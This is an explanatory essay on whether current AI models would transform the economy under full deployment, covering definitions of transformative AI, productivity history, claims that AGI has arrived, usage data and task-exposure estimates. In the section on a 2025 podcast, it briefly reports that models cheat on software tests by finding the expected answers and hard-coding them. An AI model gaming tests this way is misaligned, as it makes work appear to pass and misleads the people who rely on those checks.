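# Would today's AI models transform the economy if they were fully put to work?

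## What "current models", "fully integrated" and "transformative" mean

The debate over whether today's AI models could transform the economy is about how much more the models can do than firms have so far got them to do. One side holds that models already on sale could take over a large part of office work if firms fully deployed them. The other holds that the models lack abilities that no amount of deployment would supply. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions, because a claim can be true under one meaning of "current models" or "transformative" and false under another.

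In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about advanced AI to people having different targets in mind: a technical capability, its deployment, or a change in society. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that plenty of disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information.

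### One office job

An accounts-payable clerk at a building-supplies wholesaler receives invoices by email, mostly as PDFs. The clerk matches each one against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note, books it to the right account and queues it for payment. Most go through without trouble, but the others take up the afternoon. A supplier has billed for forty pallets when the warehouse counted thirty-eight, or an email announcing new bank details may be fraudulent. The clerk also knows that one supplier always lists freight separately, though nobody has written this down.

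A language model can read an invoice and compare it with an order. To do the job, it would also need a login to the accounting system, access to the mailbox and delivery records, and permission to release payments up to some limit. It would need a way to send questions to the warehouse foreman and keep the answers for months. Somebody would have to check its work and take responsibility for any wrong payment. The wholesaler might do better to change the job itself, for instance by making suppliers send invoices in a fixed electronic format, so that a short delivery can be spotted when it reaches the warehouse.

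A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An *AI agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It picks a step, uses a software tool such as a database query, reads the result and picks the next step, until it reaches a goal or gives up. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. For the clerk's job, the scaffold would include the link to the mailbox, a file of notes on each supplier, and a rule that a human approves any change of bank details. *Full integration* means that every firm that could profit from a model has given the model access, data and tools, and has reorganised work around it, including changes such as the new invoice format.

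Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a more precise test. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Full integration has no such deadline, so it also includes slower reorganisations. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. Automation requires enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the people now doing the task, so a model could have the necessary skills but still be unable to automate the task because too few chips exist.

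### What a freeze would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of deployment, people often suppose that AI capability stops improving today. This *freeze assumption* has at least three readings, which lead to very different answers.

The fixed-weights reading is the strictest and allows no further training. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Engineers could still write better scaffolds, such as by giving the clerk's replacement a better supplier file or a second model to check the first, but they couldn't add abilities that the weights don't support.

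Under the new-data reading, developers apply today's training methods to new material. For example, a developer might collect a hundred thousand settled invoice disputes and train the model on them, rewarding it for the right outcome. This changes the model's weights but requires no new discovery. This reading makes the claim "current AI could do this job" much easier to defend, because it covers models that do not yet exist.

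On the continued-progress reading, training runs keep growing and algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, so "today's models" means the next few generations. Davidson estimated in 2023 that better algorithms alone were roughly doubling each year what developers could get from a given amount of computing power.

Many disputes come from mixing these readings. Suppose a critic shows that an agent forgets the supplier's freight habit from one month to the next, and a developer replies that the next version will be trained for that. Both may be right, because the critic means a model with fixed weights and the developer means one trained on new data. The readings can also get mixed in a company trial. A firm that spends eighteen months on integration will probably switch to newer models along the way, so its final gain will reflect both better deployment and better models.

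"Current" also needs a date. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In the same month, Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, noted that AI tools had slowed experienced developers on complex, realistic coding work because the tools struggled with unstated requirements. That weakness is also relevant to the clerk's job.

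A year later, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. When run as agents, models at this level often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Output per hour, and what one point adds up to

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. Sytsma splits its growth into three parts: a more skilled workforce, more or better equipment per worker ("capital deepening"), and a remainder, which is growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP). TFP is output relative to all measured labour and capital used. If the wholesaler buys an expensive AI system and two clerks then handle the work of four, labour productivity in that office has doubled. TFP rises only by the part of that gain left after accounting for the cost of the system. A boom in data-centre building can therefore lift labour productivity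 while TFP barely moves.

Small differences in growth add up. An economy that grows 3% a year instead of 2% is about 10% larger after ten years than it would have been, and about a third larger after thirty.

### A ladder of thresholds

The computer and internet boom is the most familiar benchmark. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), labour productivity grew 1.5% a year from 1990 to 1995, 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000 and 3.0% a year from 2000 to 2005, before growth slowed to 1.7%. By 2005, output per hour was about 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

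Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology transformative when it changes the course of human life in a practically irreversible way. They distinguish three levels by how broad and extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative" AI would remake one domain, as nuclear weapons remade war. "Transformative AI" would affect most important aspects of life and raise productivity across the economy, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative" AI would change basic measures of human welfare as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. They thought that wider use of the AI of the time could be narrowly transformative, for example through surveillance or drone swarms. They left open whether it could also match the effects of electricity, and people now debate the same question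 about far stronger models.

The order changes, though, when the technologies are ranked by yearly growth. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth Accounting in Economic History*, compare how much each technology contributed to labour productivity growth at its peak. Steam added about 0.3 percentage points a year in Britain, and only well into the nineteenth century. Electricity added 0.37 points a year in the United States in the 1920s, even with an allowance for knock-on gains in factories that reorganised around electric motors. Computing and communications added 1.5 points a year between 1995 and 2004. Electricity has its higher rank because it is used so widely and because modern life would collapse without it, which a yearly growth figure does not capture.

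A technology can also contribute to growth without accelerating it. Those 1.5 points were already included in American productivity growth at the time, and made up about half of it. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that American growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each remade the material world. New technologies seem to have kept growth going as older sources ran down. So AI could contribute a point a year without growth rising by a point.

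The highest standard is a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the term "transformative AI" became widely used with that meaning. Holden Karnofsky defined it in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because readers kept taking this for something smaller, Muehlhauser explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that the phrase meant far more than business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and that the second and third industrial revolutions would not have qualified.

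Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative" as raising world economic growth to 20 to 30% a year, according to Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. That is ten times today's 2 to 3%, and matches the tenfold acceleration in world output growth from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The definition includes full integration, because Cotra assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable. Growth during the Industrial Revolution itself was much slower than 20 to 30%. By Crafts and Woltjer's figures, British GDP growth rose from 1.2% a year in the late eighteenth century to 2.3% in the middle of the nineteenth. World growth of 30% a year has no precedent. Davidson calls it explosive growth, and calculates that at ten times the usual pace the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from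 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose an intermediate threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. They require total factor productivity (TFP) to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports on his blog. The threshold depends on the period used for that average. American TFP grew 0.79% a year between 1974 and 2012, which implies a threshold of roughly 2.4 to 4%. Crafts and Woltjer's figures for 1890 to 1990 average about 1.5%, which raises it to about 4.5 to 7.5%.

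If an economy would otherwise grow 2% a year and each gain adds to that growth, a decade at each threshold works out roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Growth | Output after ten years, compared with the 2% path |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification, at its measured peak | 0.37 points extra | 4% higher |
| Computer and internet boom | 1 point extra for five years, then 1.5 | 13% higher |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with the 1974–2012 average | 1.6 to 3.2 points extra | 17 to 36% higher |
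| Industrial Revolution, by its acceleration | 20 to 30% a year in all | 5 to 11 times as large |

### A threshold stated in jobs

Karnofsky found the comparison with the Industrial Revolution too loose to judge by, so he added more concrete tests. Meeting any one of them is enough for AI to count as transformative. One test is met by AI systems that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. This requires less than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly the same range of abilities as a human. Working unaided is still a demanding condition, since an agent that handles the wholesaler's invoices while a person approves each payment would not count.

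The test is also about what AI can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. So someone can consistently believe that models will soon pass it and that 20% annual growth is decades away or will never happen.

Davidson's 2023 report links the two kinds of threshold. It estimates when AI could readily automate 20%, and then 100%, of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls this figure rough and probably a little high on one count, since many tasks have a physical side. The gain would equal 10% of world output. If firms took a decade to automate the work, that would add about one percentage point to growth each year, close to the effect of the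 computer boom. If they took two or three years, the rise in growth would be unprecedented in the modern record of rich countries.

### From ability to growth

Several steps separate the clerk's invoices from any of these thresholds. A model must be able to do the separate tasks and combine them into finished work that a professional would accept. If it gets nine invoices in ten right but someone must still open all ten to find the bad one, the wholesaler saves little. The model also has to stay reliable as suppliers and rules change, which may require learning on the job. Firms have to give it access and rebuild their routines around it. Even then, tasks that AI does not speed up, such as getting a manager's signature or delivering goods by lorry, limit how much more the firm can produce. The remaining gain appears in the national figures as higher output per hour, possibly years late, because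 firms must first spend heavily on redesign and training that the accounts mostly do not record as investment.

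## The essays that say AGI is already here, and the replies

Since 2023, several researchers, investors and executives have declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. Most of their essays don't claim that this nearly answers the economic question, even though a machine as broadly able as a person might be expected to do a person's job. The essays that come close to claiming it rely on more than general intelligence.

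### Competence without special training

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, discusses the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and its rivals. It first distinguishes narrow AI from general AI. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance and train it for them, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue. A general system can also do things its designers never had in mind.

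Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are general in this sense. The models cover almost any topic that people have written about online, do jobs from summarising to customer service, and work in dozens of languages. Some also handle images and sound. Above all, they can often do a new task without further training if a user describes it in the prompt or shows a few examples, which is called in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that flaws don't disqualify a system. ENIAC, built in 1945, was far slower and less reliable than any modern computer, but it still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They conclude that AI has already achieved generality, the key property of AGI.

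The essay limits its claim to information tasks that have measurable results and can be posed and answered in ordinary language. It also concedes that the models of the time were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, even though they passed the exams. A model may pass the bar exam because its developers tuned it to that kind of question, without having the wide range of related abilities that a person who passes almost certainly has.

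Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also list four reasons why people resist their conclusion: distrust of the tests, attachment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. These reasons might explain the resistance, but they are not evidence for the conclusion.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan reads "AGI" even more plainly. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026), he dates its arrival to 2020, when OpenAI researchers reported that a single model, GPT-3, beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. He suspects that people in the industry hesitate to declare AGI because "it feels like more should have changed". He also distinguishes a model's "immediate generality", its ability to respond to almost anything at once, from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person who keeps working on a problem until it is solved, which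 is what employers mostly pay for.

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas restated his case to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, he said, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Two pioneers of AGI research, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, disagreed. Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material and use far less computing power. Goertzel said that OpenAI's newest model did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint may be a good reason to withhold the label, but doing the same work faster raises output per hour. Agüera y Arcas's distinction helps defend the claim that AGI is here but weakens any economic conclusion from it. If a barely articulate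 system can be general, an employer can't tell from a system's generality whether its work will be good enough to pay for.

### Judging machines by what they do

The most debated essay is a commentary in the journal *Nature* from February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

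1. Humans have general intelligence, although no human knows everything or masters every task.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. We should hold machines to the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard, across many fields and at considerable depth.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

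Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a summary for the University of California. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen's team judged that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few humans reach it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which is evidence for the top tier as well. However, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than the one OpenAI was selling, and that the company used the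 model on sale only to formalise and verify the result.

The commentary also answers a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Language models set no goals of their own, but an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent without setting any either. They have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not make him less intelligent. They assert falsehoods, but people with false memories do too and are still intelligent. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

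These answers are partly convincing if the question is whether a model is intelligent, but employers care about several of the things they set aside. An accounts clerk who chases a missing delivery note without being asked is worth more than one who waits for instructions. The chess comparison involves two players who have already finished learning, whereas a wholesaler that changes its approval rules needs someone who can learn the new ones within days.

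Most critics dispute the step from behaviour to intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence, and too broad because a good imitation would satisfy it. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however convincing it becomes, because we know what kind of methods produce it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, argues more carefully that a gigantic look-up table could in principle give all the right answers with no intelligence. He says that when we infer intelligence as the best explanation of someone's behaviour, we should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further, arguing that the known mechanism, statistical prediction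 of the next fragment of text, already explains what language models do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything.

Vannacci's argument proves less than he wants. Developers know the training objective and the arithmetic, but they lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged, as Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's authors, says himself. Saying that a model predicts the next word doesn't explain what the network has to compute to predict well. This doesn't undermine Maudlin's point, which requires only that a system's origin be relevant evidence.

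Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the economic question. A commenter on Feser's blog observed that computers able to do any human job would have massive consequences whether they were really intelligent or only simulating intelligence. For example, a model that only seems to understand an invoice may still match it correctly.

One version of the objection does matter at work, because it predicts that models will behave differently from people. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that two processes can give the same answers in familiar cases and different answers in unfamiliar ones. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people tended to lower their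 confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input pointed out the uncertainty. At the wholesaler, the same tendency could lead a model to approve a fraudulent change of bank details. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently, but a firm can check this with a trial.

Another part of their case is weaker now. They played down AI proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were obscure, but Navier–Stokes is well known.

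Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. He accepts that only the result matters in some work. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. More practically, he argues that calling a model "general" doesn't show whether it suits a particular task. Comforting a lonely person, for example, may take more than producing comforting words.

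The philosopher P. D. Magnus rejects the question in the commentary's title. In *Turing cycles*, Magnus (2026) calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He also notes a shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence. Magnus has the stronger argument, because the test results are so uneven.

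The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. If a model's abilities can differ this much, nobody can infer from the word "AGI" how strong it is in any one of them.

### An agent that can "figure things out"

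Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay the venture-capital firm published that January, comes closest to an economic claim. It defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, which takes knowledge, reasoning, and repeated attempts until something works. Training on large amounts of text supplied the knowledge, giving models longer to work on a problem supplied the reasoning, and coding agents such as Claude Code have now added the repeated attempts. Sequoia therefore calls agents that work for long stretches "functionally AGI".

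The essay's main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent finds hundreds of profiles on LinkedIn, decides that job titles aren't very informative, and looks instead for people whose conference talks drew an audience. It narrows these to people with a real following on Twitter, then to those who have been posting less, which may mean they are bored at work. Three people remain. One has just changed jobs and another has just raised money for their own company, so the agent drafts an email to the third, completing the whole search in 31 minutes.

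The story is a good example of an agent changing its approach without instructions. But Sequoia doesn't name the company, and the story ends at the draft, so readers don't learn whether the candidate was interested or any good. Sequoia admits that agents still invent facts, lose track and sometimes take the wrong approach. Its proposed test is whether you can "hire" an agent, and it lists products that it says already work as a law associate or a recruiter, but it gives no evidence of how well they do the job. As an investor, Sequoia also has an interest in founders believing its claims.

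The essay itself estimated that agents in January 2026 could work reliably for about 30 minutes. It predicted that this time would double about every seven months and reach a full day by 2028. Agents now often finish day-long software tasks, well ahead of that schedule, but finishing tasks often is a weaker standard than finishing them reliably, and agents are strongest at software.

A month later Gordon (2026), in *AGI is here*, similarly declared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to be AGI on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that in 2018 he would have expected AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He called a system with these abilities "minimum viable AGI". The word "attempt" makes this a much lower bar than an employer would set. In the comments he said he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument and was mostly conveying his alarm.

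Gordon's critics there replied that the models were much less competent outside coding and could neither plan over long periods nor keep learning. One commenter suggested that AGI was "latent", meaning that no current model deserved the name but a good enough scaffold around current models could produce a passable version. This claim about deployment bears more directly than Gordon's on what today's models could do.

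### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither defined the term, and Huang didn't mention the test he had offered in March, the ability to create a billion-dollar company. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which would make declaring its arrival a very large economic claim. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

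The research firm Forrester had at least written down its criteria a year earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It puts Astra at the first of four stages, "competent". Its evidence comes mainly from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved more of its working memory, and it wrote its own software tools during the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

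Forrester concedes that Astra lost what it had learned when the run ended and was weakest at collaboration. Forrester's definition of AGI also requires action across domains, but its first stage requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. A system at that stage would fail Karnofsky's test of transformative AI, which requires AI to do most jobs unaided.

In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin gave a small example of how much time supervising AI can take. He asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

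Halperin would look for economic transformation in real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by about a point. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of that to investment in data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence of what the models could do under full integration, because investors price in what they expect firms to do.

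### What else the economic conclusion needs

Set side by side, the essays claim very different things about work.

| Essay | What counts as AGI | What it claims about work |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Competence on tasks without special training | Great value in the years ahead |
| Sloan, January 2026 | The plain meaning of "general" | No claim that work has changed |
| Sequoia Capital, January 2026 | The ability to figure things out | Firms can already "hire" agents |
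| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Profitability is a possible result of intelligence, not part of it |
| Gordon, February 2026 | Thinking, planning, achieving goals and attempting most tasks | He can delegate more coding than to a junior engineer |
| Forrester, September 2026 | Learning, collaborating and building tools across domains | Effective in one domain under close supervision |

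A generally intelligent model may still lack other abilities that work requires. In people, these abilities tend to come with general intelligence, so employers can hire for general ability. Someone who passes an accountancy exam can almost certainly also remember last week's instructions, ask for help when a task is beyond them, and get better at the job over several months. Anyone who argues that a generally intelligent model could transform work has to show separately that it has these abilities.

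An agent has to maintain quality over a whole job. If it gets each step of a twenty-step task right 98% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The agent, or the scaffold around it, also has to retain what it learns. And the full cost, including the time people spend checking, has to be lower than the cost of having people do the work.

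Even a cheap and reliable agent needs permission to act. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI systems, however capable, cannot replace medical researchers if society doesn't let AI run large experiments on people. Full integration doesn't remove every legal or social limit. For AI to transform the economy, the tasks it takes over must also make up a large share of output, and the remaining tasks must not hold the rest back.

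Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no threshold of capability will trigger sudden economic effects. They find a fault in each of three kinds of AGI definition. Definitions based on economic impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world, so nobody can test for them in a laboratory. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply and tell us little about its effects. Definitions based on test performance encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful. People can therefore judge whether a system was transformative only afterwards, once firms have developed products, trained staff and changed their routines.

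This is a strong argument against treating an announcement of AGI as an economic event, but it doesn't show that today's models are too weak to matter. If the gains depend on products and reorganisation that don't exist yet, current models could have a lot of unused value. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to help existing AI spread.

General intelligence isn't necessary for economic transformation either. Electric motors transformed the economy without it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to come long before it is humanlike in every respect. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite small productivity forecasts and firms' disappointing returns as evidence against AGI, but poor returns count against general intelligence only if a generally intelligent system would have paid off by now. That depends on how quickly firms could have put it to use.

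## How much work today's models could do, and how much they are used for

Some people who build and sell AI models say that firms could use them far more than they do. In May 2025, two Anthropic researchers made one of the boldest such claims on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Trenton Bricken said that even if AI progress "totally stalls", white-collar work should be automated within five years, and Sholto Douglas agreed.

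The transcript shows that this claim relies on the new-data reading of a freeze, which lets the models change, and isn't about the models of the time. Bricken reasoned that data on office tasks is valuable and fairly easy to collect, so developers could afford to teach a model every task one by one. Douglas said that "the current suite of algorithms" would be enough if developers had the right data.

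The method they had in mind was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where success is easy to check, as with code, which can be compiled and tested. Douglas gave this as part of the reason models had improved so much at programming. When Patel asked what data would do the same for office work, Douglas suggested that a model could first train on recordings of workers' screens, then learn from broader results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up.

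Cost is a weak objection to this plan. By Davidson's rough figures, the world spends about $50 trillion a year on labour, so a thousandth of that would pay for $50 billion of data collection every year. Getting a trustworthy signal of success is harder. In the accounts clerk's job, the supplier usually provides one by eventually accepting the payment or complaining. But fraudulent changes of bank details are rare, and a firm may never find out which of its decisions were nearly wrong. Douglas also said that models cheat even on software tests, by finding the expected answers and writing them into the code. Patel's own objection was that models don't learn on the job as people do.

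Douglas also forecast in the same conversation that within about a year software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, and that has come true. This is good evidence that training works where results are easy to check, but it came from newer models and is little evidence about handling invoices. He also thought it very likely that an AI would be able to step into an office job within two years, by May 2027.

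Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argues that if AI development stopped, organisations would still need years to absorb what existing models can do. This fits the fixed-weights reading, but it is a more modest claim than saying that today's models could automate office work.

### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI took a similar position around the start of 2026. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models could do far more than most people experienced day to day. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said that firms had integrated advanced tools only lightly into their work, according to Fortune (2026).

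In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure the "capability overhang", the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It measured use by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber.

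These figures compare users with one another, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that they don't measure the limit of what the tools can do. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with physics will use more reasoning than someone who asks for recipes, even if both are getting everything they need. Friar described the same result as "seven times the amount of intelligence", which treats the amount of text generated as a measure of its value. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That may be because the features help, or because people whose work suits the features use them more.

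Usage figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers pay for, are better evidence of slow deployment. Among people who used it at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Some may not have needed these features, but it's unlikely that one office worker in eight has no use for search.

By June 2026, the 10% of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. By then the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers. Agents generate a lot of text per task, so the gap between firms would widen if the leading firms simply moved from chat to agents first. The gap still suggests that many firms use the products far less intensively than the leaders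 do. But OpenAI sells those products, and more output doesn't necessarily mean more finished work.

### From a task list to a percentage

Economists estimate *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could speed up or perform, according to some stated test. The best-known estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

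They started with O\*NET, a US database of occupations that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters then put each task into one of three groups:

- E0, no exposure: a language model would not cut the time needed by half, or would lower the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a worker with access to the model alone could do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not be enough, but raters could easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time.

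The model described in the instructions could process only about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it. Tasks that needed image abilities were grouped into E2 for the analysis. Human annotators and GPT-4 applied slightly different wordings of the rule.

Eloundou and colleagues turned the ratings into three scores. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, and zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Beta, their main measure, gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody still has to build the software:

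beta = share of tasks in E1 + ½ × share of tasks in E2

In the human ratings, interpreters and translators have an alpha of 76.5% and a beta of 82.4%. An occupation with seventeen tasks would get these scores if thirteen were in E1, two in E2 and two in E0. Its alpha would be 13/17, or 76.5%, and its beta, which counts each E2 task as half, would be 14/17, or 82.4%.

To get from occupations to the whole economy, researchers weight each score by employment or wages. The wage version is:

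exposed share of wages = total of (workers × average wage × exposure) ÷ total of (workers × average wage)

For example, if 50,000 translators earned $60,000 each, their wages would total $3 billion, and at a beta of 82.4%, about $2.5 billion of that would count as exposed. Eloundou's team counted workers instead. They found that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks. With added software, that share rose to between 47% and 56%.

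The translator's exposure of 82% corresponds to a saving of only about 38% of the working day, if all tasks take equally long and the model exactly halves the time needed for each E1 task. The rule also counts tasks that a person must still finish. One worked example given to the raters puts prescribing medication in E2, although a doctor has to make the final decision.

Most of the measured potential also depends on software that raters had to imagine. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. Counting all the imagined software in full raised that share to 49%. Much of that software now exists, and models can read far longer documents and handle images, so the 2023 ratings probably understate what a model alone can do today.

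The ratings are rough. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for alpha and 0.59 for beta, although the two agreed better on whole occupations. The annotators knew language models well but mostly didn't do the jobs they were rating. Eloundou and her co-authors also warn that task lists may leave out skills that a job requires but nobody writes down. The clerk's knowledge that one supplier always lists freight separately is one example.

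### Three later estimates

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues), published by the consulting firm McKinsey in November 2025, gives the largest of the recent estimates, that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. Agents account for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. The researchers divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, judged what level of human ability each one requires, and compared that with the abilities machines had demonstrated.

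Yee and colleagues use "agents" more broadly than AI researchers do, to mean any technology that can automate non-physical work, including ordinary software with no AI in it. They also count technology that has worked only in a laboratory. But the 57% figure comes from the more cautious of two scenarios based on expert estimates, and the faster one gives 65%. About 65% of American work hours need no physical abilities, so the 44 points are roughly two-thirds of all non-physical work. They say that adoption could take decades and that the 57% figure is not a forecast of job losses.

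In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could perform a much smaller share of work, 11.7% when weighted by wages, worth about $1.2 trillion a year. They listed more than 13,000 AI tools, from programming aids to systems that automate office routines, and used a language model to match the tools to the skills each occupation needs. People reviewed the results. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could perform it using an existing tool. The estimate excludes robots.

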